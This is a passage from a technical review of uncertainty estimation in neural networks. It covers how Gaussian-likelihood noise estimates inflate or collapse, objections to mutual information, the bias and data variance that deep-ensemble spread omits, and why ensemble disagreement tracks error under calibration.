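The excess stays within a fairly narrow range while the true noise grows sixteenfold, as expected from the formula if the networks fit the curve about equally badly each time. The estimate is therefore five times too high when the labels are clean but only about a third too high when they are very noisy.

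A test on real images shows the same effect more cleanly. Zhang and colleagues took a network already trained to estimate depth in indoor photographs and added noise with variances of 0.01, 0.25 and 1 to the labels. The fitted variances were 0.105, 0.344 and 1.093, so the excess was between 0.093 and 0.095 each time. Some of that may be noise already in the depth labels. They propose estimating the noise in each label separately, under the constraint that it averages to zero. This removes the part of the excess that comes from a constant error in the mean, and it lowered the first estimate in the table from 2.53 to 1.77.

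Jiménez and colleagues use this result to argue that bias distorts both the epistemic and the aleatoric estimates, and they show the inflation in a synthetic regression problem.

The Gaussian likelihood may also make errors in the mean harder to correct. Each example's gradient with respect to the predicted mean μ is proportional to (y − μ)/σ̂², where σ̂² is the predicted variance. Where the network fits badly, σ̂² grows, which shrinks the gradient and can let the bad fit persist. Seitzer and colleagues analysed this problem in 2022 and proposed reweighting the loss. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026), a study of networks that predict input-dependent noise, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues mostly did not see the problem. They suspect that earlier experiments stopped training before the mean had converged.

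### Networks that memorize their labels

The derivation assumed fresh labels, but training uses labels that the network has already fitted. In the shrunken-average example, the average squared residual is 1.114 on the ten training labels and 1.274 on fresh ones. If the predictor were the plain average of the labels, with no shrinkage or seed error, the average squared residual on the training labels would be 0.9, which is below the true noise. The more closely a model fits its training labels, the smaller the residuals it learns the noise from.

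As the residuals of an overparameterized network go to zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to σ̂² approaches 1/(2σ̂²). This is positive and grows as σ̂² shrinks, so training drives the predicted variance towards zero ever faster. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) describes the same collapse as an extreme form of overfitting. At a training input, every member of an ensemble of these networks would reproduce the same noisy label and predict almost no noise. Both parts of the total variance would then be close to zero, however large the real noise was.

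Jordahn and colleagues found the collapse in practice with several training methods, on data that included molecular properties, house prices and people's ages in photographs. The predicted variances were often close to zero everywhere. They often still ranked inputs correctly by noise, though, and multiplying them all by one constant, fitted on held-out data, restored the right scale. A collapsed noise estimate can therefore be useful for ranking inputs, but not for stating what share of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the predicted noise in the temperature example collapsed from 4 to nearly 0 and the spread stayed at 2, almost all of the uncertainty would appear epistemic.

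Their own method trains a network to predict only the mean, freezes it, and then fits the noise on held-out examples, using simple linear functions of the network's intermediate layers. It uses these layers because a network trained only on the mean may discard information that affects only the noise. On most targets, the method scored at least as well as networks that learned mean and noise together, and on one molecular property it outperformed them with as few as 200 held-out examples.

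Learning the variance on held-out data prevents its collapse but not its inflation, because the expected squared residual there is σ² + (f − μ)², which includes the error in the mean. Jordahn and colleagues acknowledge that this method attributes the whole residual error to aleatoric uncertainty. A modeller can thus estimate the total error reliably, but cannot separate noise from error in the mean using the Gaussian likelihood alone.

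Classifiers have no separate noise output, but memorization can affect them too. Log loss on a single label is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 1, so training to the end pushes the entropy at training inputs towards zero. Jordahn and colleagues argue that smoothness gives classifiers some protection. If a classifier's function is smooth, its probabilities must change gradually from one class to the other, so its predictions near the boundary must be uncertain. A smooth mean doesn't constrain a regression network's noise output in this way, because the two outputs are separate.

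### Objections to mutual information

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that mutual information does not behave as a measure of ignorance should. Houlsby and colleagues had proposed mutual information in 2011 for choosing which examples to label in order to learn about the model's parameters.

Their main example is a learner who knows nothing about the probability θ of a positive label and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The formulas give this learner 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, although one would expect all of it to be epistemic. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for the learner described earlier who is sure that θ is either 0 or 1, even though that learner has ruled out every value in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude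 that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses, not lack of knowledge.

The 0.28 bits are easier to defend if epistemic uncertainty means reducible error. If θ really is equally likely to take any value, the label's average entropy is 0.72 bits, which no amount of knowledge would remove. Predicting 0.5 gives an average log loss 0.28 bits higher, so the formulas give the right answer for this learner. But a learner may be ignorant without believing that all values are equally likely, and Wimmer and colleagues doubt that any single probability distribution can represent complete ignorance.

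They also object that mutual information changes when a belief shifts without widening. They report 0.04 bits for a θ spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 for one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. The second figure appears to be a mistake, since the integral gives 0.043 bits, against 0.039 for the first interval. Mutual information does increase, though, and it increases more towards the edge, reaching 0.068 bits for the interval from 0.6 to 1. This is reasonable under log loss, which penalises a given error in a probability more heavily near 0 or 1. Anyone who wants a measure that doesn't depend on location can use the quadratic version, which gives 0.027 for all three intervals.

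They also object that the average entropy is taken over the learner's beliefs and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real noise. This objection is harder to answer. In the ensemble whose members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average entropy is 0.47 bits, but the real noise is 1 bit if the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and 0 if the first class is certain. The estimate is reliable only when epistemic uncertainty is already low.

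Wimmer and colleagues illustrated the problem by training ensembles of ten networks on between 1 and 100 percent of a dataset of small images. The noise in the task does not depend on the amount of training data, so a good aleatoric estimate should stay roughly constant, but the average entropy started high and fell as data were added. Mutual information was also surprisingly low for the smallest training sets, where the networks were least accurate. The average entropy therefore included much of the epistemic uncertainty, as the aleatoric estimate from a Gaussian likelihood does in regression.

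Another test reduced the resolution of the images, in some cases to three pixels by three. As accuracy collapsed, the average entropy rose but mutual information stayed very low. This is weaker evidence against the formulas, because lowering an image's resolution removes information about its class and so does increase the noise.

### How closely the two estimates move together

If the formulas separated two kinds of uncertainty, some inputs should score high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh looked for such inputs in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), using the twelve-method comparison mentioned earlier, which included a deep ensemble of five networks. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the rank correlation between average entropy and mutual information ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the methods. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, it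 was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

ImageNet itself causes some of this correlation, because it contains fewer photographs that confuse human annotators than clear ones, so networks are trained on fewer of them. To estimate how much correlation is unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced each network's average entropy with the entropy of the labels that several human annotators gave to the same image. The rank correlation with the networks' disagreement, measured by the log-loss variance term, was then at most 0.45. That figure is probably somewhat low, because a handful of annotators gives only a rough estimate of the true noise, and measurement error usually weakens correlations. But it would have to be much too low for unavoidable correlation to explain the values of 0.78 and above.

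Average entropy and mutual information are never negative and add up to the total, so both must be near zero wherever the ensemble is confident and unanimous. In a dataset with many easy images, this alone makes the two rankings similar. Mucsányi and colleagues also attribute the similarity partly to both estimates coming from the same network outputs. Adding blur and other corruptions to the ImageNet photographs should have raised epistemic uncertainty in particular, but it hardly lowered the correlation.

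The overlap matters in practice. The 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues still follows the usual practice of using total uncertainty to reject doubtful predictions and the epistemic estimate to detect unfamiliar inputs. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, however, the aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, and the epistemic estimate predicted notably well where human annotators disagreed.

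These experiments covered two image datasets and concentrated on fully trained networks with plenty of data, where little epistemic uncertainty may remain. Mucsányi and colleagues note that small training sets could give different results. They also found two scores on ImageNet with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The aleatoric score was the entropy of a single network's prediction, and the epistemic score was the distance between an image's internal representation and those of the training images. The distance score was unrelated to disagreement among annotators and was the best of all the scores at detecting corrupted photographs. However, it had an unusual advantage because its designers' procedure requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, and the examples used here were corruptions of the same kind and severity as those in the test. It was no longer ahead at the next level of severity.

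## What the spread leaves out

The members of a deep ensemble share a training set, so they share any error that comes from it. To see which errors these are, write member j's prediction at an input as

μⱼ = f + b + d + eⱼ

Member j's prediction is f + b + d + eⱼ, where f is the true mean of the label and the bias b is the average prediction over all training sets and seeds, minus f. The shift d is how far this training set moves the average over seeds, and eⱼ is how far member j's seed then moves its prediction. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels the bias and shift and leaves only eᵢ − eⱼ, so nobody can recover b or d from the members' disagreement, however many members there are.

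In the law of total variance given earlier, the data variance is the average of d² and the seed variance is the average of eⱼ². The spread estimates only the seed variance, and only for the training set at hand. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) separates out the interaction between training set and seed, and shows that, in a simplified model, this interaction can make the test error diverge when the model has just enough parameters to fit its training labels.

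Mutual information behaves slightly differently, because a shared error can push the averaged probabilities closer to 0 or 1, where the same disagreement produces higher mutual information. But if every eⱼ is zero, the members predict identical probabilities and the mutual information is zero, whatever b and d are. For classifiers, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) similarly separates disagreement among the members from the whole ensemble's variation across training sets.

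### A test with a known answer

Measuring the data variance takes many training sets, and measuring the bias takes the true function. Jiménez and colleagues, whose position paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, obtained both by generating their own data from

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + ε

where x lies between 0 and 1 and the noise ε has variance x⁴. On the left, below x = 0.4, the labels are almost free of noise but the function is hard to learn. It oscillates more than seven times there, about six of them before x = 0.1. On the right it declines smoothly, but the labels are noisy. A good method should therefore report mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

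One study compared a deep ensemble of ten networks with what it called the reference distribution, the distribution of a network's predictions over both training sets and seeds. It approximated this distribution by drawing 20 training sets and training ten networks with different seeds on each. The average variance within each group of ten estimates the seed variance, and the variance of the 20 group averages estimates the data variance.

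On the left, the ensemble got both kinds of uncertainty wrong. It reported substantial noise where there was almost none, because a network that learns its noise from its own errors counts errors in the mean as noise. It also reported little epistemic uncertainty, although its predictions clearly missed the true function. More training data lowered the spread further without correcting the predictions there. These are the averages over test inputs:

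| | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Variance over training sets and seeds | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Spread of the deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bias of the deep ensemble | 0.147 | 0.100 |

Jiménez and colleagues compare the bias directly with the spread, but the bias is in the units of the label and the spread is in squared units. Squaring the average bias gives 0.022 and 0.010. The average squared bias cannot be smaller than these values, so it was at least two and a half times the spread at both sizes. The bias figures come from only five runs, so they probably include some data variance, which the spread also omits.

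The sixfold gap between the first two rows at 100 points may be exaggerated, because the reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data while the ensemble's networks apparently trained for 250. At 500 points, both groups seem to have trained for 500 passes, and the gap was about threefold. Input by input, the spread was much closer to the seed variance than to the total, as expected from the algebra. The seed variance was also the larger part of the total at almost every input.

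Jiménez and colleagues argue that if the estimates fail on a problem with a single input variable, they are unlikely to work on modern datasets with many. But this problem is harder than it looks, because only about 3 percent of the training points fall below 0.1 under the distribution they used for x. A training set of 100 therefore has about three points there to trace six oscillations, which makes a large bias unavoidable. The experiment proves that an ensemble can be confidently wrong in this way, but it doesn't show how often that happens on ordinary data.

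### Are the estimates lower bounds?

Jiménez and colleagues ran the same test on seven other methods. With 100 data points, four gave variances between 0.003 and 0.009, far below the reference value of 0.041. These were an ensemble trained on resampled data, Monte Carlo dropout (one network with random units switched off at each prediction), a Gaussian process, and evidential regression, in which one network outputs its own epistemic uncertainty. Three approximations to Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, gave values above the reference: 0.079 for variational inference, 2.1 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 4.2 for the Laplace approximation. Jiménez and colleagues attribute these high values to the methods' failure to learn the underlying distribution from so little data.

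They advise users in safety-critical work to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, check separately for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge, and use several methods together. The lower-bound advice is clearly unsafe for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation, whose estimates were still around 30 times the reference variance at 500 points.

The advice is right about a single member of a deep ensemble because, averaged over training sets, the member's reducible error includes the seed variance and so cannot be smaller than it. But people use the ensemble's averaged prediction, and with M members its error includes only 1/M of the seed variance. If the bias and data variance are small, the spread can be larger than the averaged prediction's reducible error.

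A second experiment shows that this can happen with real data. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 training sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. Seed variance averaged 0.0096 and data variance 0.0033. A deep ensemble trained on 1 percent of the trips had a spread of 0.0083, which is 86 percent of the seed variance and 64 percent of the total. The spread was below the total for either 70 or 80 percent of test trips (the paper gives both numbers).

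Averaging ten such networks would leave a combined seed and data variance of about 0.0043. The spread of 0.0083 would then overstate the reducible error unless the squared bias exceeded 0.004. The paper does not report the bias for this dataset. The ensemble's average noise estimate was within 0.0004 of the value from networks trained on all the trips, which suggests the bias was small on average. However, that comparison would not reveal any bias shared by both sets of networks, and the two noise estimates differed more where the ensemble was most biased.

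Leaving out the data variance matters most to someone who wants a confidence interval for the true mean. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) reports simulations in which intervals from deep ensembles tended to be too narrow. A modified ensemble that partly retrains its members on altered data gave 80 percent intervals that were 13 to 36 percent wider on three datasets, with more accurate coverage. Intervals from both kinds of ensemble still missed the true mean too often at inputs with high bias.

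### Ensembles whose members see different data

If the members trained on different data, their disagreement would include some data variance, though the gain may be small. In tests by Jiménez and colleagues, an ensemble whose members each trained on a 60 percent resample had almost the same spread as the deep ensemble, at 0.006 against 0.007 on the synthetic data and 0.0082 against 0.0083 on the taxi trips.

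*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) audited 14 studies that used ensembles to estimate uncertainty in medical image segmentation. Ten claimed to use a deep ensemble, but seven of these used models from cross-validation, each trained with a different part of the data held out. With five folds, any two models share three quarters of their training data. If each model were a plain average of the labels, the disagreement between models would include only about 31 percent of the data variance.

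Kirscher and colleagues then compared the two kinds of ensemble on three datasets. The deep ensembles were better calibrated, while the cross-validation ensembles matched disagreement among human annotators slightly better on two of the three. Part of the deep ensembles' advantage may come from their training data, since each member trained on all of it and each cross-validation member trained on only 80 percent.

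### The case that the missing variance is small

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, agree that the members of a deep ensemble differ only because of their seeds, but argue that seeds cause most of the epistemic uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the label and the network's weights under a Bayesian posterior. A Bayesian learner gets this posterior by starting with a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, and updating it on n training examples.

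For a large network this is too expensive to compute exactly, so Jain and Bates first derive an approximation. The entropy −Σ pₖ log pₖ has second derivatives −1/pₖ. Expand it around the average prediction and average over the posterior, and the first-order terms vanish, which leaves

mutual information ≈ ½ Σ Var(pₖ) / p̄ₖ

For the belief mentioned earlier, with the probability of a positive label spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, this gives 0.038 bits, and the exact value is 0.039. In well-behaved models the posterior variance of pₖ shrinks like σₖ²/n, where σₖ² depends on how strongly the data constrain the weights that affect pₖ. Hence

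mutual information = (1/2n) Σ σₖ²/pₖ + terms that shrink faster than 1/n

For a coin with unknown probability p of heads, σₖ² is p(1 − p) for both outcomes. The sum is then 1, so the mutual information after n flips is about 1/(2n) nats, whatever p is.

The bootstrap, a standard way to imitate drawing new training sets, gives predictions with the same limiting variance. Jain and Bates repeatedly retrain the model, each time giving every training example a new random positive weight, and compute the mutual information from the retrained models' predictions as one would for an ensemble. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information tends to 1 as n grows. In a simulation with logistic regression, 100 bootstrap fits agreed closely with an exact Bayesian calculation.

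When the retraining also uses different seeds, the estimate splits in two. Average the predictions over seeds within each reweighted dataset, and let H̄ be the average entropy of these seed-averaged predictions. Then

resampling part = entropy of the overall average − H̄

seed part = H̄ − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose two networks trained on one reweighted dataset assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 to a class, and two trained on another assign it 0.7 and 0.5. Averaging over seeds gives 0.8 for the first dataset and 0.6 for the second, and the overall average is 0.7. The mutual information among all four networks is 0.0734 bits, of which 0.0349 comes from resampling and 0.0385 from the seeds. A deep ensemble's mutual information has the same form as the seed part, but its networks are trained on the original dataset.

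Jain and Bates measured both parts on four tasks: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, ISIC (900 training images of skin lesions) and AG News (120,000 news articles). The first two columns of results are slopes of lines fitted through the origin, so they show how large one quantity is relative to the other on average.

| Task | Seeds per dataset | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ensemble estimate relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble estimate and seed part |
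|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part therefore made up about 65 to 83 percent of the bootstrap estimate. The deep ensemble recovered most of that estimate and ranked inputs in nearly the same order. The proportion was similar in the taxi experiment by Jiménez and colleagues, where the data variance was about a third of the seed variance.

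The resampling part's true share may be smaller than the table shows. Each dataset's average still contains a tenth of the seed variance with ten seeds, or a quarter with four, and this remainder counts towards the resampling part. Subtracting it would lower the four ratios to roughly 0.11, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.32.

On the other hand, reweighting may change a network less than new data would. An overparameterized network can fit every label exactly whatever positive weights the examples have, and reweighting adds no new examples. The networks for CIFAR-10 also trained for only 15 passes through the data. Averaging ten of them raised accuracy from 83 to 89 percent, a sign of unusually large seed variance.

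These proportions vary between networks. In the widest networks that Neal and colleagues tested, the data variance was the larger part. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that a setting of the training procedure can determine the size of the spread. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, and the weights keep their random starting values in all other directions. The variance over seeds of the prediction for a new input is therefore α² times the squared length of the part of that input outside the span, where α is the scale of the starting weights. Doubling α quadruples this variance even if the data stay the same.

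Jain and Bates conclude that a modeller who wants to reduce uncertainty may do better to train a larger ensemble than to collect more data. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, had already proposed comparing seed variance with data variance to decide where to spend effort. Training more networks makes sense for someone who has only one, but an ensemble of ten has already removed nine tenths of the seed variance, so adding members can gain little more. More data can reduce both the data variance and the seed variance, and often the bias. In the synthetic test by Jiménez and colleagues, seed variance fell as the training set grew.

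### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

Jiménez and colleagues agree with Jain and Bates that the spread measures the seed variance. Jiménez and colleagues would compare it with the expected distance between the prediction and the truth, which includes the bias, whereas Jain and Bates would compare it with the Bayesian mutual information, which does not. For example, with unlimited data from a curve, a Bayesian who considers only straight lines becomes certain of the best one, so the mutual information falls to zero while the approximation error remains.

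Jain and Bates rule out that case by assuming the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its weights gives exactly the true class probabilities at every input. This makes the approximation error zero. Their other assumptions ensure that the fitted weights converge to the true ones as data accumulate, so estimation bias disappears too.

The squared bias shrinks faster than the variance as the number of labels grows, so it does not appear in the 1/n term. In the earlier ridge regression example, the squared bias is two and a half times the data variance with ten labels, but only about a fortieth of it with 1,000. If real networks behaved the same way, a method that ignored the bias would lose almost nothing.

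Yet the same assumptions remove the seed variance. If only one setting of the weights is right and training reliably finds the best fit to the data, every seed leads to essentially the same network. Under the theorem, the bootstrap estimate is then correct because of its resampling part alone. In the experiments, most of the estimate came from the seed part, so those networks cannot have been close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and a unique best setting of the weights are doubtful for deep networks. Their measurements are good evidence that seeds cause much of the variance in the networks they tested, but much weaker evidence that a deep ensemble approximates the Bayesian quantity. The experiments did not measure the bias, so they provide no evidence about its size.

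Young gives an example in which the spread fails to measure even the Bayesian quantity. Suppose a single hidden coin flip determines every label in a region where there are no training examples. The best prediction for that region is a probability of one half. If training leads every network to this prediction, the spread is zero, although the mutual information is one bit and one label from the region would reveal the result of the flip.

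Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, responds to Jiménez and colleagues with a more modest standard that a spread can meet. An ensemble is "epistemically calibrated" if, within each group of inputs that share the same distribution of member predictions, the label occurs as often as the members predict on average. The variance of the predictions then equals their expected squared distance from the label's true frequency in that group. Hoarau proves that the spread of such an ensemble adds no information about the label beyond the average prediction, so it cannot reveal bias. Hoarau argues that users can still trust the spread locally.

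An epistemically calibrated ensemble's spread can be trusted only across groups of inputs. Suppose the members' predictions have the same distribution, with mean 0.5, at two equally common inputs whose true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The outcome occurs with frequency 0.5 across the two inputs, so the ensemble is epistemically calibrated. But its average prediction is off by 0.2 at each input, and the spread would be the same if both true probabilities were 0.5.

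## When the spread does track the error

Any error that all members share cancels out when their predictions are compared, so the spread does not include it. The spread can still track that error well if members tend to disagree more on the inputs where they are wrong together. In image classification, this pattern is strong enough that two networks disagree nearly as often as each of them errs.

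### Why a calibrated ensemble disagrees as often as it errs

Suppose that each member of a very large ensemble votes for one of two classes without giving a probability. Suppose also that the votes are calibrated, in the sense that among all inputs at which a fraction q of the members vote for class 1, a fraction q have class 1 as their recorded label.

Two members picked at random disagree if the first votes for class 1 and the second for class 2, or the other way round:

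chance of disagreement = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

A single member errs if the label is class 1 and it votes for class 2, or the other way round:

chance of error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

With q = 0.8, the probability that a member disagrees with another member and the probability that it disagrees with the label are both 0.32. They are equal because calibration makes the label behave like the vote of one more member. The 0.32 is the error rate of a typical member, whereas the majority vote would be wrong at only 20 percent of these inputs.

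In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved this equality for any number of classes and showed that calibration need only hold on average over the classes.

The equality can be restated in terms of bias and variance. Write each vote and each label as a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for the other, so that two different votes are a squared distance of 2 apart. Half the expected squared distance between two members' votes is then the disagreement rate, and it is also the variance of the votes. Half the expected squared distance between a vote and the label is the error rate, which by the usual decomposition is half of noise plus squared bias plus variance. Disagreement therefore equals error exactly when

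noise + squared bias = variance

(The training set is fixed here, so the squared bias includes the data variance.) The equality says nothing about how the left side divides. Two situations are consistent with q = 0.8:

| | Every input has an 80 percent chance of class 1 | 80 percent of inputs are certainly class 1, the rest certainly class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.32 | 0 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.32 |
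| Variance of the votes | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The members disagree equally often in both cases. In the first, the averaged vote is exactly right and no predictor could improve on it, while in the second a perfect predictor would make no errors.

### The equality in trained networks

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, had already found that two networks trained on separate halves of a dataset disagree about as often as each of them errs. The two rates need not match. If both networks have an error rate of 10 percent on a two-class problem, they could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of inputs, depending on how much their errors overlap.

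Jiang and colleagues expected much less disagreement between networks that share a training set, but they found almost as much. These are their averages for a standard image network, ResNet-18, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the examples | 0.335 | 0.302 |
| Training data | 0.341 | 0.354 |
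| Training data and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |

The first two rows correspond to a deep ensemble, where the disagreement was about a tenth lower than the error. Across networks of different widths, depths and batch sizes, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. Disagreement also tracked small differences in accuracy between these networks. The R² was generally above 0.85, but nearer 0.7 among networks that were all trained with data augmentation or all trained without it.

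Because the disagreement rate equals the variance of the votes, the table also helps separate the sources of variance. Fixing the training data lowers the disagreement rate from 0.348 to 0.307, so the data alone account for about 12 percent of the variance. That supports Jain and Bates's view that seeds account for most of it. But fixing the starting weights and varying only the data does not lower the rate. The starting weights seem to have almost no effect of their own, and most of the variance comes from their interaction with the data.

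Disagreement equals error only in total across the test set. Disagreement among the members is higher than their error on a sizeable share of individual inputs and lower on another sizeable share. Jiang and colleagues, like Nakkiran and Bansal before them, rejected the simplest explanation for the equality, that networks always get easy inputs right and guess at random on hard ones. That would make disagreement match error at every input.

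### How much rests on calibration

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that the equality between disagreement and error follows almost directly from calibration and depends little on having an ensemble. The disagreement rate is 1 − Σ p̄ᵢ², averaged over inputs, where p̄ᵢ is the share of votes for class i. This is also the error rate the votes would have if the labels followed the same proportions, and calibration is the assumption that they do. A single calibrated network that drew its answers at random from its predicted probabilities would also satisfy the equality.

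This makes the method circular as a way to estimate accuracy without labels. Checking that an ensemble is calibrated on the new data requires labels, and anyone who has them can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this, but think calibration may be safe to assume when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They sorted test images by predicted error and measured calibration as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. Calibration worsened steadily, even on images from the training distribution. It was worse throughout on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The equality is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a user most wants to rely on it.

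The same experiment also supports disagreement as a guide to error. The actual error rose almost linearly with the predicted error, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. Kirsch and Gal say that the calibration measures do not explain this. A user with some labelled data could estimate the gap and correct for it, as long as new inputs resemble the labelled ones. The gap can change when the distribution changes. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement still equalled error under many shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but not all.

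Calibration at q = 1 also requires members to be right whenever they are unanimous, so it rules out by assumption the failure that the spread is most likely to hide. If members are unanimous and wrong at 5 percent of inputs, those inputs add 5 points to the error rate and nothing to the disagreement. Total error and total disagreement can still match if members disagree needlessly on other inputs, and to some extent they do. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that repeated training runs disagree more on misclassified images, but also disagree on correctly classified ones. Matching totals therefore do not show that unanimous predictions are safe.

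### Bias and variance at single inputs

Chen, Lukasik and colleagues make a stronger claim in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024). They measured bias and variance separately at every test image and found that the two were nearly proportional.

Their networks gave probabilities instead of votes. For each image they averaged the predicted probabilities over many trained networks, 20 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and up to 100 on the smaller datasets. The squared bias was the squared distance from this average to the recorded label, and the variance was the mean squared distance of the individual predictions from the average. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of the squared bias:

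| Dataset | Network | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.897 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-8 | 0.882 | 0.979 |

A slope of 0.9 means that the variance rises about eightfold when the squared bias rises tenfold. In the main experiments, each network had its own resample of the training data, but the pattern hardly changed when the networks differed only in their random seeds, so it applies to deep ensembles.

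The relationship between bias and variance did not appear in very small networks, and it became clearer as networks grew. It disappeared when Chen and colleagues used the bias and variance of log loss instead of those of squared error. All the experiments were on image classification. The measured bias also includes any noise in the label, because it is the distance to a single recorded label.

The most important condition for the spread to track the error is that the prediction is correct. On misclassified images, the squared bias was larger than the variance, so the spread understated the error. Chen and colleagues suggest using the variance to estimate the error of individual predictions when there are no labels, but without labels a user cannot tell which images are misclassified, and the estimate would be too low for those images. Even among correct predictions, the range of variances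 at a given squared bias widens as the bias grows, so the variance is least precise as an estimate of the error where the bias is large.

### Two explanations for the alignment

The first explanation is calibration again. Recall the quadratic measure U(p) = 1 − Σ pᵢ², for which the U of the averaged prediction equals the members' average U plus the variance of their probabilities. If the averaged prediction is calibrated, its expected squared distance from the label is its own U. Hence, on average over inputs with the same prediction,

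noise + squared bias = variance + average U of the members

The variance can therefore never exceed the left side, and the two are equal only if every member puts all its probability on one answer. Members that vote always do this, which is why the earlier version lacked the last term. In a probabilistic ensemble, the variance is close to the total error only when the predicted noise is close to zero.

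This explains the averages but not what Chen and colleagues measured at single images. In the example with q = 0.8, the averaged vote is (0.8, 0.2) and the variance is 0.32 everywhere. The squared distance to the label is 0.08 where the label is class 1 and 1.28 where it is class 2. The average is 0.32, as calibration requires, but neither group of inputs is aligned. Their numerical check is also weak support. For small networks on CIFAR-10, the two sides of the equation differed by 0.63 to 0.76, on a scale where the largest possible squared distance is 2. These differences were within the limits of 0.70 to 0.90 set by the networks' poor calibration, but almost any result would have met limits that wide.

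The second explanation starts from neural collapse, a regularity that appears late in the training of classifiers. The last layer's internal representations of the training images in each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. Chen and colleagues assume that a test image lands at the point for its class plus a random displacement that differs from network to network. With two classes, this amounts to saying that a member's log-odds for the correct class are

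2s + L

where s is the distance of the class points from the centre, and L is random with mean zero and a fixed distribution. One parameter, s, then controls both bias and variance. When s is large, nearly all members are confident and correct, and both are small. When s is small, both are larger.

In their formulas for this case, as s goes from 1 to 3, the squared bias for one class falls from 0.042 to 0.00016, a factor of about 270, while the variance falls from 0.050 to 0.0023, a factor of 22. If images differed only in s, the slope of the fitted line would be about 0.55 over this range, well below the measured 0.88 to 0.96. The model explains why bias and variance rise and fall together, but not why they are almost proportional. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect the alignment in regression, where Jiménez and colleagues found a small spread next to a large bias in a synthetic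 experiment.

### Memorized label noise

If the spread matches the total error, it must also match the irreducible part that comes from noise. Noise probably enters the spread through memorization.

Nakkiran and Bansal demonstrated this with CIFAR-10 images relabelled as either animals or objects. They changed the label of 30 percent of the cats in the training set to "object" and trained a network until it fit every label. On new images, the network classified roughly 30 percent of cats as objects and mostly classified other animals correctly, even though the training labels did not identify which animals were cats. The best rule would have classified every cat as an animal, but the network behaved as if it drew each answer at random from the distribution of the noisy labels.

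Suppose that members of an ensemble do this independently, so that for any given cat 70 percent vote "animal" and 30 percent vote "object". Two members disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The averaged vote is (0.7, 0.3), which exactly matches the distribution of the labels, so it has no reducible error. All of the 0.42 is therefore aleatoric uncertainty, but the standard formulas would count it all as epistemic, because each member puts all its probability on one answer.

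That 0.42 is seed variance, a part of the error that someone who uses a single member can remove by averaging. For someone who already uses the average, a high spread here does not show that anything remains to be learned. More data may not lower the spread either, since Nakkiran and Bansal do not expect networks that fit every label to approach the best rule if the networks grow with the dataset.

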